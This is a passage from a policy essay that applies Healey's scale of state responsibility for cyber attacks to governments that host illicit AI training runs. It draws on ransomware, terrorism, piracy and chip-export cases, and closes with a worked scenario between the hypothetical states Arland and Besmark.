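Some improvements in evidence always strengthen deterrence in the model. Fewer false alarms help because each remaining alarm is more believable. Detecting more attacks also helps, as long as the defender can identify who carried out the newly detected ones. The defender is better off missing an attack than detecting it and suspecting the wrong party.

Detecting more attacks can backfire if it is hard to tell who carried out the newly detected ones. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, Iran faces attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israel's attacks, and only Saudi attacks look Saudi. Fear of retaliation leads Israel to attack at only 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at only 50%. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it was missing, but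 they look like Saudi ones. When an attack looks Saudi, Iran can no longer be sure enough to retaliate, so Saudi Arabia starts to attack at every opportunity. That makes an Israeli-looking attack more likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops punishing Israel too, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

Evidence can also do harm by being too conclusive. In another example, the United States retaliates against some apparent attacks from North Korean servers, although they may be false alarms. It then discovers code that only North Koreans use and that it can sometimes find after a real attack. When investigators don't find the code, the United States becomes more doubtful that the attack was real and retaliates less. North Korea then attacks at one in three opportunities, up from one in four.

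Besmark could make this mistake with Healey's scale. If its investigators became good at finding written orders to hackers, its ministers might come to expect such an order before they imposed sanctions. Arland's officers would then be safer giving their orders orally.

Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance. It should respond more strongly to some attacks, but perhaps less strongly when the evidence is especially ambiguous. It should concentrate on the adversaries it can most easily deter, who may not be the most aggressive. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, add that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling its ability to retaliate, even if it cannot attribute attacks reliably.

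These results concern idealised players. The model assumes that a defender would want to retaliate if it knew the culprit, and it leaves out any retaliation in return. It shows which threats could work in principle, but not whether a real government would give way.

### Seven months of talks with Russia

In 2021 the US government tried something close to Healey's telephone call. At a summit in Geneva that June, Biden told President Vladimir Putin that he expected Russia to act against ransomware gangs, and the two presidents set up a joint group of experts. In July the gang REvil attacked Kaseya, an American software company, and Biden telephoned Putin. Biden told reporters that he expected Russia to act against operations from its soil, even those the state did not sponsor, if the United States gave it enough information about who was responsible, according to CyberScoop (2021).

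The Kremlin then said that it had received no requests from Washington in the previous month, while a US official said there had been "multiple, specific requests for action", according to The Moscow Times' *Biden Tells Putin to Act Against Ransomware Groups* (2021). Outsiders could not tell who was right, so they learned little from the call about which rung Russia was on. A request that other governments could see would have been a better test.

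The United States also acted against ransomware gangs without going through Russia. RSIS (2021), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the White House invited 30 countries, but not Russia, to a ransomware summit in October. In November the US government announced the arrest of several REvil members and offered up to $10 million for information on the gang's leaders.

On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had broken up REvil at the request of US authorities, which Asia Times (2022) called a dramatic shift. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), an official said that the United States had passed information to Russia through the expert group, and that one of those arrested was responsible for the attack on the US fuel pipeline the previous spring.

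These arrests are the best evidence that pressure moved the Russian government. They followed seven months of requests, they targeted a gang the Americans had complained about, and the FSB said it had acted on the American request. But they also came as tension over Ukraine was rising, six weeks before Russia invaded. Moscow may have made the arrests mainly to have a concession to offer in bargaining over Ukraine.

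The cooperation was also narrow. Russian courts later convicted eight REvil members, but Conti's leader stayed free, so the arrests do not show that the Russian government had stopped tolerating ransomware in general. On either explanation, the government could act against REvil once it chose to, so it had not been on rung 2 for that gang.

### Punishment after the invasion

Hakmeh and colleagues examine what Ukraine and its allies did about Russia's cyber proxies after the invasion, mainly between 2022 and 2024. Police and technology companies seized servers and web domains, prosecutors charged hackers, and European governments expelled hundreds of Russian diplomats. In July 2025 Britain sanctioned 18 Russian military intelligence officers and three of their units.

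Some of these measures damaged particular groups, at least for a time. But Hakmeh and colleagues find no public evidence that the measures changed the Russian government's reliance on proxies. The government went on tolerating, and sometimes indirectly helping, hackers who served its aims. The finding is limited because nobody outside the Kremlin knows how many more groups the government would have supported without them.

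The finding is evidence against the idea that pressure will change a determined government, but it is an imperfect test of Healey's proposal. Many of the measures targeted individuals, who often had few assets in the West. Most of the expulsions did not concern a specific cyber incident. The European Union had planned a graduated set of responses much like Healey's, but it needed unanimity to impose sanctions and used them less than it intended.

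Russia was also already under heavy sanctions because of the war, and it could not expect them to end if it arrested a few hackers. In the model's terms, tolerating a gang added little to the punishment Russia would have suffered anyway. Hakmeh and colleagues blame poor coordination and want prosecutions, sanctions and seizures to reinforce one another. That might increase the punishment enough to matter, but the record so far is just as consistent with a government that would not give up its proxies under any penalty its opponents were willing to impose.

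### Sponsors of terrorism

Governments have put much heavier pressure on states that shelter terrorists, with mixed results. In October 1998 Turkey massed troops on its border with Syria and threatened war over Syria's support for the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. Within weeks, Syria expelled the group's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, and agreed to ban the PKK's activities. Syria continued to support other armed groups, including Hezbollah in Lebanon.

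Libya took much longer to give way. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions to make it surrender two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya handed them over in 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions. That same year the Council demanded that the Taliban government in Afghanistan surrender Osama bin Laden and imposed sanctions, but the Taliban went on sheltering him.

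All three governments knew exactly what they had to do, so a clear demand was not enough by itself. Syria faced an immediate threat from a much stronger neighbour, and Libya had oil revenue and foreign trade to protect, but the Taliban had few foreign ties to lose.

Governments that passively support a group may respond more to danger at home than to foreign pressure. Saudi Arabia became much stricter about al-Qaeda's fundraising after the group bombed housing compounds in Riyadh in May 2003, although US officials had been pressing the Saudi government since the attacks of September 2001. A ransomware gang that avoids victims in its host country gives the government there no such reason to change.

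A few famous cases show that pressure can end a government's support for one group without ending its support for others. They can't establish how often pressure works, because they leave out the many quieter demands that governments met or ignored.

### Pirates in the Strait of Malacca

Healey points to a success against piracy in the Strait of Malacca, between Malaysia and Indonesia, where attacks reportedly fell by 95% after those two countries and Singapore began to cooperate. Time's *How to Defeat Pirates* (2009) gives matching numbers, with 38 attacks in 2004 and two in 2008.

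Raymond (2009) gives a fuller history in *Piracy and Armed Robbery in the Malacca Strait*. The table combines her figures with Time's total for 2008. Both sources use data from the International Maritime Bureau, an industry body that records attacks on ships.

| Year | Attacks | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 75 | Foreign governments began to press Malaysia and Indonesia to act |
| 2004 | 38 | The three navies began coordinated patrols in July; a tsunami struck on 26 December |
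| 2005 | 12 | Indonesia increased its own patrols in July; the war in Aceh ended in August; joint air patrols began in September |
| 2007 | 7 | Patrols continued |
| 2008 | 2 | Patrols continued |

Attacks did not fall immediately after the joint sea patrols began. They stopped for some weeks after the tsunami, which devastated Aceh, an Indonesian province where many pirates probably lived. The peace agreement there then disarmed rebels and sent home more than 25,000 soldiers. Both sides had faced accusations of piracy. The air patrols made about eight flights a week, but continuous cover would have needed 70. Raymond still credits the patrols with deterring pirates, because attacks stayed low after life in Aceh largely recovered.

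The bureau's director gave more credit to Indonesia acting alone. In TerraDaily's *Piracy In Malacca Strait Down Thanks To Indonesia Patrols* (2005), he attributed the fall in attacks in the second half of 2005 to the large sea and air patrols that Indonesia had launched that July. Attacks in the first nine months of the year fell from 25 in 2004 to 10 in 2005, partly because of the tsunami.

The 95% figure is therefore accurate but does not measure the effect of cooperation, let alone of blame. There is better evidence that foreign pressure made the three governments act. In March 2004 a US admiral suggested sending special forces on fast boats to patrol the region's sea lanes. Malaysia's prime minister replied, "I think we can look after our own area", and by July the three navies were patrolling. Time also reports that governments in the region feared outside intervention. Malaysia and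 Singapore had a further reason to act because they depended heavily on trade through the strait.

The improvement in the Malacca Strait seems to have lasted. The *Annual Report 2025* of ReCAAP ISC, a centre in Singapore where governments share information about piracy, counts only one incident there that year. It counts 107 in the Singapore Strait, which brought the total for the two straits to a record 108. The centre's figures are not directly comparable with the bureau's.

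The same report gives a clearer example of what a government can do once it acts. Indonesian police arrested members of a gang in July 2025 and made further arrests in August. There were 94 incidents in the first seven months of the year and 14 in the last five. The time of year probably doesn't explain the drop, since most of the previous year's incidents came in the second half. In its *Half-Yearly Report 2026* (2026), ReCAAP ISC recorded 21 incidents in the first half of 2026, down from 80 a year earlier, and attributed the decline to precautions on board ships as well as to the police.

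### Governments that can't and governments that won't

Indonesia in the 2000s was both unable and unwilling to stop the pirates. According to Raymond, its navy had 114 ships to guard some 17,000 islands, and only about a quarter of the ships were fit for use at any time. Threats of sanctions could not have made more of them usable. Japan donated patrol boats, and the United States helped pay for radar stations.

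The official budget covered only 25–30% of what the Indonesian military spent, and some of the rest probably came from illegal activities, including piracy. Extra boats would not stop officers who shared in the profits. Indonesia also publicly denied the scale of the problem, which reflected unwillingness rather than a lack of resources.

If Arland has no investigators, sanctions may leave it with less money to hire any. Pressure can still make sense if it targets something Arland can do, such as accepting foreign investigators or passing a law against hacking.

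Besmark could therefore offer help first, with a specific task and a deadline. A government that lacks the means to act has good reason to accept. If Arland refuses, or takes the equipment and leaves the gang alone, at least part of the problem is a lack of will. Hakmeh and colleagues suggest learning from the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses in their controls on financial crime. A similar list for cybercrime could include what each country has to fix, although a government that doesn't want foreign help or business could ignore it.

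### Staying one rung below the line

A government that knows how others will grade its behaviour can adjust it to get a better grade. If sanctions began at rung 4, where Herpig draws his line for state backing, Arland's minister could stop praising the hackers on television but keep protecting them from the police. Russia's deniable help to its proxies fits this pattern, but a government might also keep its distance because the criminals do it no harm.

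The usual reply is that penalties should rise with each rung so that no rung is free of penalty. Suppose Arland gains 2 for every rung it climbs above rung 2. If a single penalty of 20 applies from rung 4 upwards, Arland does best on rung 3, where it gains 2 without penalty. If the penalty is instead 3 on rung 3 and rises by 3 with each further rung, each step up adds more penalty than gain, so Arland does best to stay on rung 2.

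The rising penalty doesn't guarantee that result. Every rung now carries a penalty, but if tolerating the gang is worth 5 to Arland because the hackers spend their money locally, Arland will stay on rung 3 and accept the penalty of 3.

When evidence is uncertain, even a sharp line produces a smaller jump in the expected penalty. Suppose Besmark places a government above the line 30% of the time when it is really on rung 3, and 60% of the time when it is on rung 4. With a penalty of 20, Arland's expected penalty is 6 on rung 3 and 12 on rung 4. Rung 3 is no longer safe, but moving up to rung 4 now adds only 6 to the expected penalty instead of 20. Arland can also reduce its expected penalty by hiding its help to the gang instead of ending it, and a finer scale would not prevent that.

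A finer scale also has a drawback, because its lower levels need mild penalties. Baliga and colleagues find that giving a defender a weaker means of retaliation can undermine deterrence, whereas giving it one stronger than any it already has always helps. A government that once feared sanctions may worry less if it expects only a formal protest.

Healey's recommendation of aid for rung 2 may also tempt governments at the bottom of the scale. A minister who wants to protect a gang may prefer to look helpless, because he then receives training instead of sanctions. Besmark can limit this by paying in stages and withholding the next payment until Arland's new investigators have brought a case against someone who robbed foreigners.

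## Placing governments on the scale for illicit AI training, and what should follow

Healey devised his scale for cyber attacks, and nobody appears to have published a version of it, or a similar scale, for AI training. Two works come close. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* examines what a state owes when it develops or buys military AI, rather than when a private company trains a model. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes matching the duties of companies that rent out computing to the severity and likelihood of harm, the knowledge and means available, and the companies' control over the machines. Knowledge, means and control also help to place a government on Healey's scale, but the paper applies them to companies.

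The version below is therefore an extrapolation from Healey's definitions, and no government has tried it. It assumes that a treaty caps training and that the host government has joined it.

### The rungs restated

| Rung | What the government does | What would show it | What response fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibited | Halts the run when it learns of it | Inspectors get in at once and the machines go off | Help to secure the machines and the model |
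| 2. Prohibited but inadequate | Wants to halt the run but lacks laws, records or inspectors | It has no register of chip imports and asks for names and experts | Names, experts and money, with a deadline |
| 3. Ignored | Knows of the run and lets it continue | It stalls an inspection request and renews the site's permits | A short deadline, then a stop to chip sales, then sanctions |
| 4. Encouraged | Urges companies to train above the ceiling | Speeches, or prizes for the largest model | As for rung 3, plus a demand that it tell companies to stop |
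| 5. Shaped | Helps a run it knows to be forbidden | Cheap power, land or customs favours continue after a warning | As for rung 3, plus a demand that it end the help |
| 6. Coordinated | Suggests the model's purpose, size or timing | Officials' messages, or a state customer whose needs match the run | Sanctions on the officials and agencies behind it |
| 7. Ordered | Has a company carry out the run | A contract, or a state owner that used its votes to start the run | Legal demands and countermeasures against the state |
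| 8. Rogue-conducted | A state laboratory trains without the leaders' approval | The leaders close it down when they find out | A private warning to the leaders first |
| 9. Executed | A state laboratory trains on orders | State staff, a state budget and a refusal to admit inspectors | As for rung 7 |
| 10. Integrated | State and company staff train the model under one manager | Shared staff, chips and plans | As for rung 7, plus measures against the company |

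A government that doesn't know about the run still has no rung, and it should get the evidence and a request to halt.

An inspection request is the most useful test because the government has to do something that others can see. Most of the other signs are weak on their own, since governments routinely help AI companies. Malaysia, for example, approved data centre investments worth 95.8 billion ringgit in the first half of 2026, or 43.9% of all the investment it approved (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). A government with such a policy will have granted permits, land and electricity to every large AI company in the country, including any that later breaks a limit. Its support belongs on rung 5 only if officials knew about the forbidden run when they gave the support, or continued it after finding out.

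Evidence that a state is a company's customer or part-owner calls for the same caution. A health ministry that buys the company's chatbot has not asked for a larger model, and a state pension fund that holds shares in the company may never have heard of the training run. Such signs are stronger evidence in combination. If a defence ministry pays in advance for a model that nobody could build within the ceiling, it has at least coordinated the run and may have ordered it.

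Chip imports show how much training a site could do, but they don't help much in placing the government on the scale unless it keeps records of them. A government without a register might lack the staff to run one, or it might prefer not to know about the imports.

### Where training differs from hacking

A government can hardly claim that it didn't know a large data centre existed on its territory, whereas a small group of hackers can work unnoticed in a flat. A data centre with ten thousand H100 chips needs about 14 megawatts of electricity, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip once servers and cooling are included. Officials have to approve the building, and a power company has to connect it to the grid.

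But a government can know about a building without knowing what the machines inside are computing. Fourteen megawatts is only 1% of the 1.4 gigawatts that Teoh gives as the capacity of Malaysia's data centres. A power bill alone does not show whether the machines are training a new model or answering questions with an old one. What a government should have known depends largely on what it made companies report, so a treaty that required such reports would make it much harder for a government to claim it did not know.

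The larger difference is that the training may be legal. Most countries have laws against breaking into other people's computers, so a government that leaves hackers alone is usually failing to enforce its own law. A government that has joined no treaty on AI training may have no law to enforce. If it knows about a large run and does nothing, its conduct looks like rung 3, but it has broken no promise and the company has committed no offence. "Permitted" would be a fairer label than "ignored", and Besmark would have to persuade the government instead of accusing it.

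The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the agreement with the 10²⁴ ceiling, suggests offering countries that stay outside it access to the members' computers for beneficial uses. It also suggests giving poorer countries technical help and paying part of their costs. Countries that still refuse to join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and members might ban imports of their AI services. These penalties for staying outside would apply whether or not anyone in the country was training a large model, partly because members have to pay to monitor even a harmless outsider.

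The team points to North Korea, which withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and suffered heavy sanctions. But North Korea had signed the treaty, so it is a poor model for a country that never signed one. A better argument for the team's approach is that governments that control the main chip companies can refuse to supply a country without having to show that it did anything wrong. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the smallest circuits.

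As in hacking, two governments may each need a grade. If a company in Corland rents chips in Arland for an illicit training run, Arland might be on rung 2 because it keeps no list of who rents chips there, while Corland is on rung 7 because it ordered the run.

Finally, a cyberattack is over once the hackers stop, but a company that halts a training run still has the partly trained model. Besmark needs Arland's police to find and secure every copy, so a government's willingness to help still matters after the machines are off.

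### Diverted chips and rented computers

The closest real practice concerns US export rules for AI chips. Companies in other countries may have passed chips on to Chinese firms or rented them out, and the US government has had to decide how to treat those countries' governments. The comparison is imperfect because the rules are one country's law and restrict who may use the chips rather than how large a training run may be.

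On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports for the US Commerce Department, put into effect a rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence for chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world if it supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if they file monthly reports.

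The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold for "significant" computing at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, almost 50 times the 16 that the draft AI agreement would allow outside monitored sites. The rule combines the computing power of data centres that work as a single network. It also applies if a data centre starts renting to Chinese companies after the chips arrive.

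The rule deals with governments separately. The Commerce Department will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It may also blacklist the foreign companies that took part. The rule's summary does not explain what counts as tolerating evasion, or how the department would tell a government that tolerates it from one that cannot stop it.

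Even so, the rule separates the risk of diversion from the government's own conduct, while Healey's scale combines them. The risk alone is enough to trigger the licence requirement, which implies no wrongdoing by any of the five governments. A government's conduct matters only for the further penalties.

Malaysia shows how hard it would be to apply the word "tolerate". The News International's account, The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), reports that in November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, and six affiliates. It suspects them of diverting Nvidia chips to China. By then Malaysia's authorities had already taken some steps:

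- In April 2025 the police opened an investigation into US allegations about chips passing through the country, as the home minister told reporters in The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026).
- In July 2025 the government began to require permits for US AI chips leaving Malaysia.

Other facts point towards tolerance. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not require data centres to disclose who uses them. Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of the country's data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, which gives the government a reason not to investigate closely. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation, because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry said it had not cleared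 any company and was checking with customs whether chips had left the country.

The trade minister and the home minister may both have been right, if the police were investigating other companies. According to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026), the home minister would not say whether the police had found any evidence. An outsider could read these facts as a slow inquiry, poor coordination between ministries or an investigation for show, and Malaysia's grade would be different under each reading.

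After the rule came out, Malaysia said it would notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had formally stated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysia has since told them not to do business with the blacklisted firms. On 1 December the trade minister asked the United States for a list of companies that import Nvidia's advanced chips, saying Malaysia could not enforce the rules without it. In November, Singapore's authorities had similarly complained that they received little information or help from the United States during a 2025 inquiry into Megaspeed and other companies.

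On this evidence, Malaysia fits rung 2 better than rung 3. It has taken real steps and says what it lacks. But a government that can require a permit to export chips can also require one to import them, so Malaysia's lack of records is partly its own choice. Byman found the same difficulty with governments that never build up their police.

Washington can easily test whether Malaysia is unaware or unwilling to act by providing the requested list. If Malaysia receives the names and still does nothing, rung 3 becomes the better explanation. If Washington withholds the names and then penalises Malaysia for tolerating evasion, it will be punishing Malaysia for not knowing what Washington could have told it. Private companies had some of the information all along. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply some details about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services.

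Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on the same day that his government would enforce export laws but would not accept conditions that keep Chinese or other foreign companies from investing. A government can evidently cooperate against smuggling while rejecting the wider aim behind the rules, and placing it on a single rung of the scale would hide that difference.

There is also some doubt about what counted as evasion before November. In guidance dated May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said exporters needed a licence for chips meant for companies with Chinese parents. It also said genuine data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules need not stop certain ongoing activities. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful "significant but contestable". If American lawyers disagree about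 that, a foreign government had some excuse for not acting. A treaty on AI training would have the same problem in its first years unless it specified which existing sites and contracts it covered.

The threat of US controls had effects before the rule was published. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, which holds the data centre business of the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, lost an eighth of its market value within days. Such threats can easily hurt a country that relies on American chips. The damage starts before anyone has worked out what the government knew, and it affects companies that may have done nothing wrong.

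It is too early to tell whether the rule changes how governments behave, but fact-finding has been slow. About 20 months after the first allegations, nobody has publicly settled whether chips left Malaysia unlawfully, let alone whether any official knowingly ignored it.

### Days to finish a run and days to explain it

A forbidden training run could be over much sooner. Its length in days is

days = FLOP ÷ (chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 86,400)

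An H100 can perform 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. The 0.4 reflects an assumption that the chips do useful work 40% of the time, since they often wait for data or for one another. On these figures, one chip performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a day.

| H100 chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
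| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The times could be shorter. Scher and colleagues base their training cost estimates on chips that work 50% of the time and use shorter numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast. Under those assumptions, the 29 days would fall to 12.

Smugglers deal in quantities large enough to matter. A headline in Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* mentions charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips as fast as an H100, which is a common design, the servers could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days.

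The draft AI agreement gives a member five days to explain itself after a complaint. In that time, 1,000 chips would get about a sixth of the way to the 10²⁴ ceiling, but 10,000 chips would pass it on the third day and 100,000 would pass it on the first. For large data centres, the deadline is too long to prevent a breach, even if Besmark complains on the day the run starts. Arland would still have to halt the run as soon as it found out, so an honest government might stop it well before the deadline.

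A training run can pass the limit without creating a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that training the existing model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips would pass the limit within hours but need another four weeks to finish, and most of the added risk would presumably come in those weeks. For the response, the time that matters is how long the run takes to reach a size that frightens people. That is harder to calculate than the time to pass the limit, and it gets shorter as training methods improve.

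Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan leaves little time to react. Countries would keep their chips, so a government that decided to break the agreement might be able to do so quickly. If members destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would also lose the permitted uses of AI. The draft relies on inspections to make up for the shorter warning.

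Members can partly grade a government before any run begins, because permits, construction and chip deliveries come first and take far longer than three days. Other members could use that time to find out whether Arland has a register of chips, a law that lets inspectors in and somebody with the authority to cut the power. These facts show whether it belongs on rung 2. Once a run has started, Besmark has time to do little more than make a request and see how Arland reacts. It cannot expect to learn within days whether officials secretly encouraged or ordered the run, because investigators of ransomware gangs have needed years to establish similar facts.

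### One training run, three responses

There are three ways to decide how to respond when an illicit training run is discovered. The response could depend entirely on the government's rung on the scale, as Healey recommends for cyber attacks. It could depend only on how dangerous the run is, much as in the draft agreement's article on Protective Actions. Or the speed of the response could depend on the danger, while the rung determines whom to approach, whether to help or coerce, and what happens afterwards.

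Suppose Arland and Besmark have both joined a treaty that caps AI training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. A company in Arland is using 10,000 H100 chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which will take 29 days. On day 10, one of the company's engineers tells Besmark about the run. By then, it has used 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the limit. Arland's development bank owns 30% of the company, its defence ministry is a customer and its energy ministry gave the site cheap electricity.

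Two explanations fit these facts. Perhaps no minister knew about the run, and Arland's AI safety office, which has four staff, has only just heard of it and is not sure whether it is allowed to enter the building. That would put Arland on rung 2. Or perhaps the defence minister ordered the run, which would put Arland on rung 7.

**If the rung decides the response**, Besmark has to choose between these explanations before it can do much. This approach treats a helpless government fairly and rewards governments that keep good records and admit inspectors. It also fits the law on countermeasures, which allows them only in response to an earlier wrong. But the evidence that would show which explanation is right is in the defence ministry's files.

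If Besmark wrongly decides that Arland is helpless, it sends experts and money to the government that ordered the run. The minister thanks Besmark, arranges meetings, learns how much it knows and lets the run finish on day 29. If Besmark wrongly decides that the minister gave the order, it imposes sanctions and suspends a treaty with a government that would have helped. Besmark may also have broken the law itself, since at least part of its complaint was false. Arland's ministers are then busy retaliating and nobody gives the four officials the authority they need, so the run again finishes on day 29.

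Besmark could avoid both mistakes by waiting for better evidence, but then the run would finish while it waited.

**If only the danger matters**, Besmark doesn't have to guess at the government's role. It checks the engineer's story, decides that a model of this size is too dangerous and disables the machines with a cyber attack on day 12. If the minister ordered the run, this is the quickest way to stop it, and asking him would have achieved nothing. A government also can't gain time by arguing about what it knew.

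Its drawbacks appear when the government is innocent. The safety office might have cut the power the same day if somebody had sent it the engineer's evidence. Instead, Besmark has attacked Arland, whose police it needs. The company still has the partly trained model, and only Arland can search the company's offices for copies. If the engineer was mistaken about the size of the run, Besmark has also attacked a lawful business.

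Ignoring the rung is also risky when the minister is guilty. A government that orders one run may order another, perhaps in a state laboratory, and may retaliate more forcefully than a company would. Besmark needs to know about these risks before it attacks, even if it would attack anyway.

**If the danger determines how fast Besmark acts and Arland's rung on the scale guides the rest of its response**, Besmark first counts the days left and finds it can spare two of the 19. It sends Arland the site's address and the engineer's evidence, offers its own experts, and asks for the machines to be off within 48 hours. Meanwhile, it asks other members to stop supplying the company with chips and parts, which they can do lawfully without accusing Arland.

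A government that had been unable to stop the run can now do so. Its safety office takes the evidence to a judge, and the machines are off by day 12. If they are still running then, Besmark treats Arland as unwilling to stop them, without deciding whether the minister tolerated the run or ordered it. Besmark has 17 days left to impose sanctions and, if those fail and the danger is great enough, to take stronger measures. Investigators can take a year to find out who gave the order. Depending on what they find, Arland owes reparation for the run itself, owes something for failing to stop it, or receives money to hire more inspectors.

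The table shows what each mistake would cost.

| What guides the response | Besmark thinks a guilty government is helpless | Besmark thinks a helpless government is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| The rung alone | It sends aid and the run finishes | It punishes a likely partner and the run finishes |
| The danger alone | It stops this run but is unprepared for retaliation or a second run | It attacks a site that the police would have closed |
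| The danger for speed, the rung for the rest | It loses two days and gives the minister a warning | It may coerce an honest government that needed a third day |

The combined approach does best in this case because its mistakes do less harm and come to light sooner. Suppose Besmark thinks there is only a 30% chance that Arland will act. Asking first then has a 30% chance of avoiding a clash with an innocent government, and otherwise uses up two of the 19 remaining days.

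The result depends on the time available. If Besmark had found the run with three days left, the same request would have used two of them, and the case for acting at once would be much stronger. If it had found an unfinished building with no chips in it, it could have spent months finding out what the government knew. The rung should therefore matter more early on and less as the run nears completion. A fixed period of five days suits neither situation. A treaty could instead tie the deadline to the number of chips at the site, so that a government with 100,000 chips in one place would have to answer within hours.

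A short deadline is hard on honest governments with slow courts. Arland's judge might need four days to consider the case carefully, and from outside that can look like the government is stalling. Besmark can reduce the problem by asking for steps it can check, such as an open gate or a halt to the machines while the court decides. If the run turns out to be lawful, a pause of a few days costs the company some money, but the company can resume the run afterward.

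A harder problem is that the approach depends on people being able to judge the danger. In the case above, Besmark knows the number of chips and the size of the run, but not what the model will be able to do. If governments overrate the danger, they will rush and coerce one another over harmless models. Such mistakes do less harm when the measures are reversible. That is a reason to begin with a pause and a stop to chip deliveries, and to require much better evidence about the model before anyone uses force.

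None of the three approaches works equally well against every country. Malaysia depends on American chips, so its government would take a threat to withhold them seriously. If the host were the United States or China, other governments would have little to threaten it with. Grading such a government might still help others decide what to say to it and how much of its reply to believe, but would give them no new way to make it stop.
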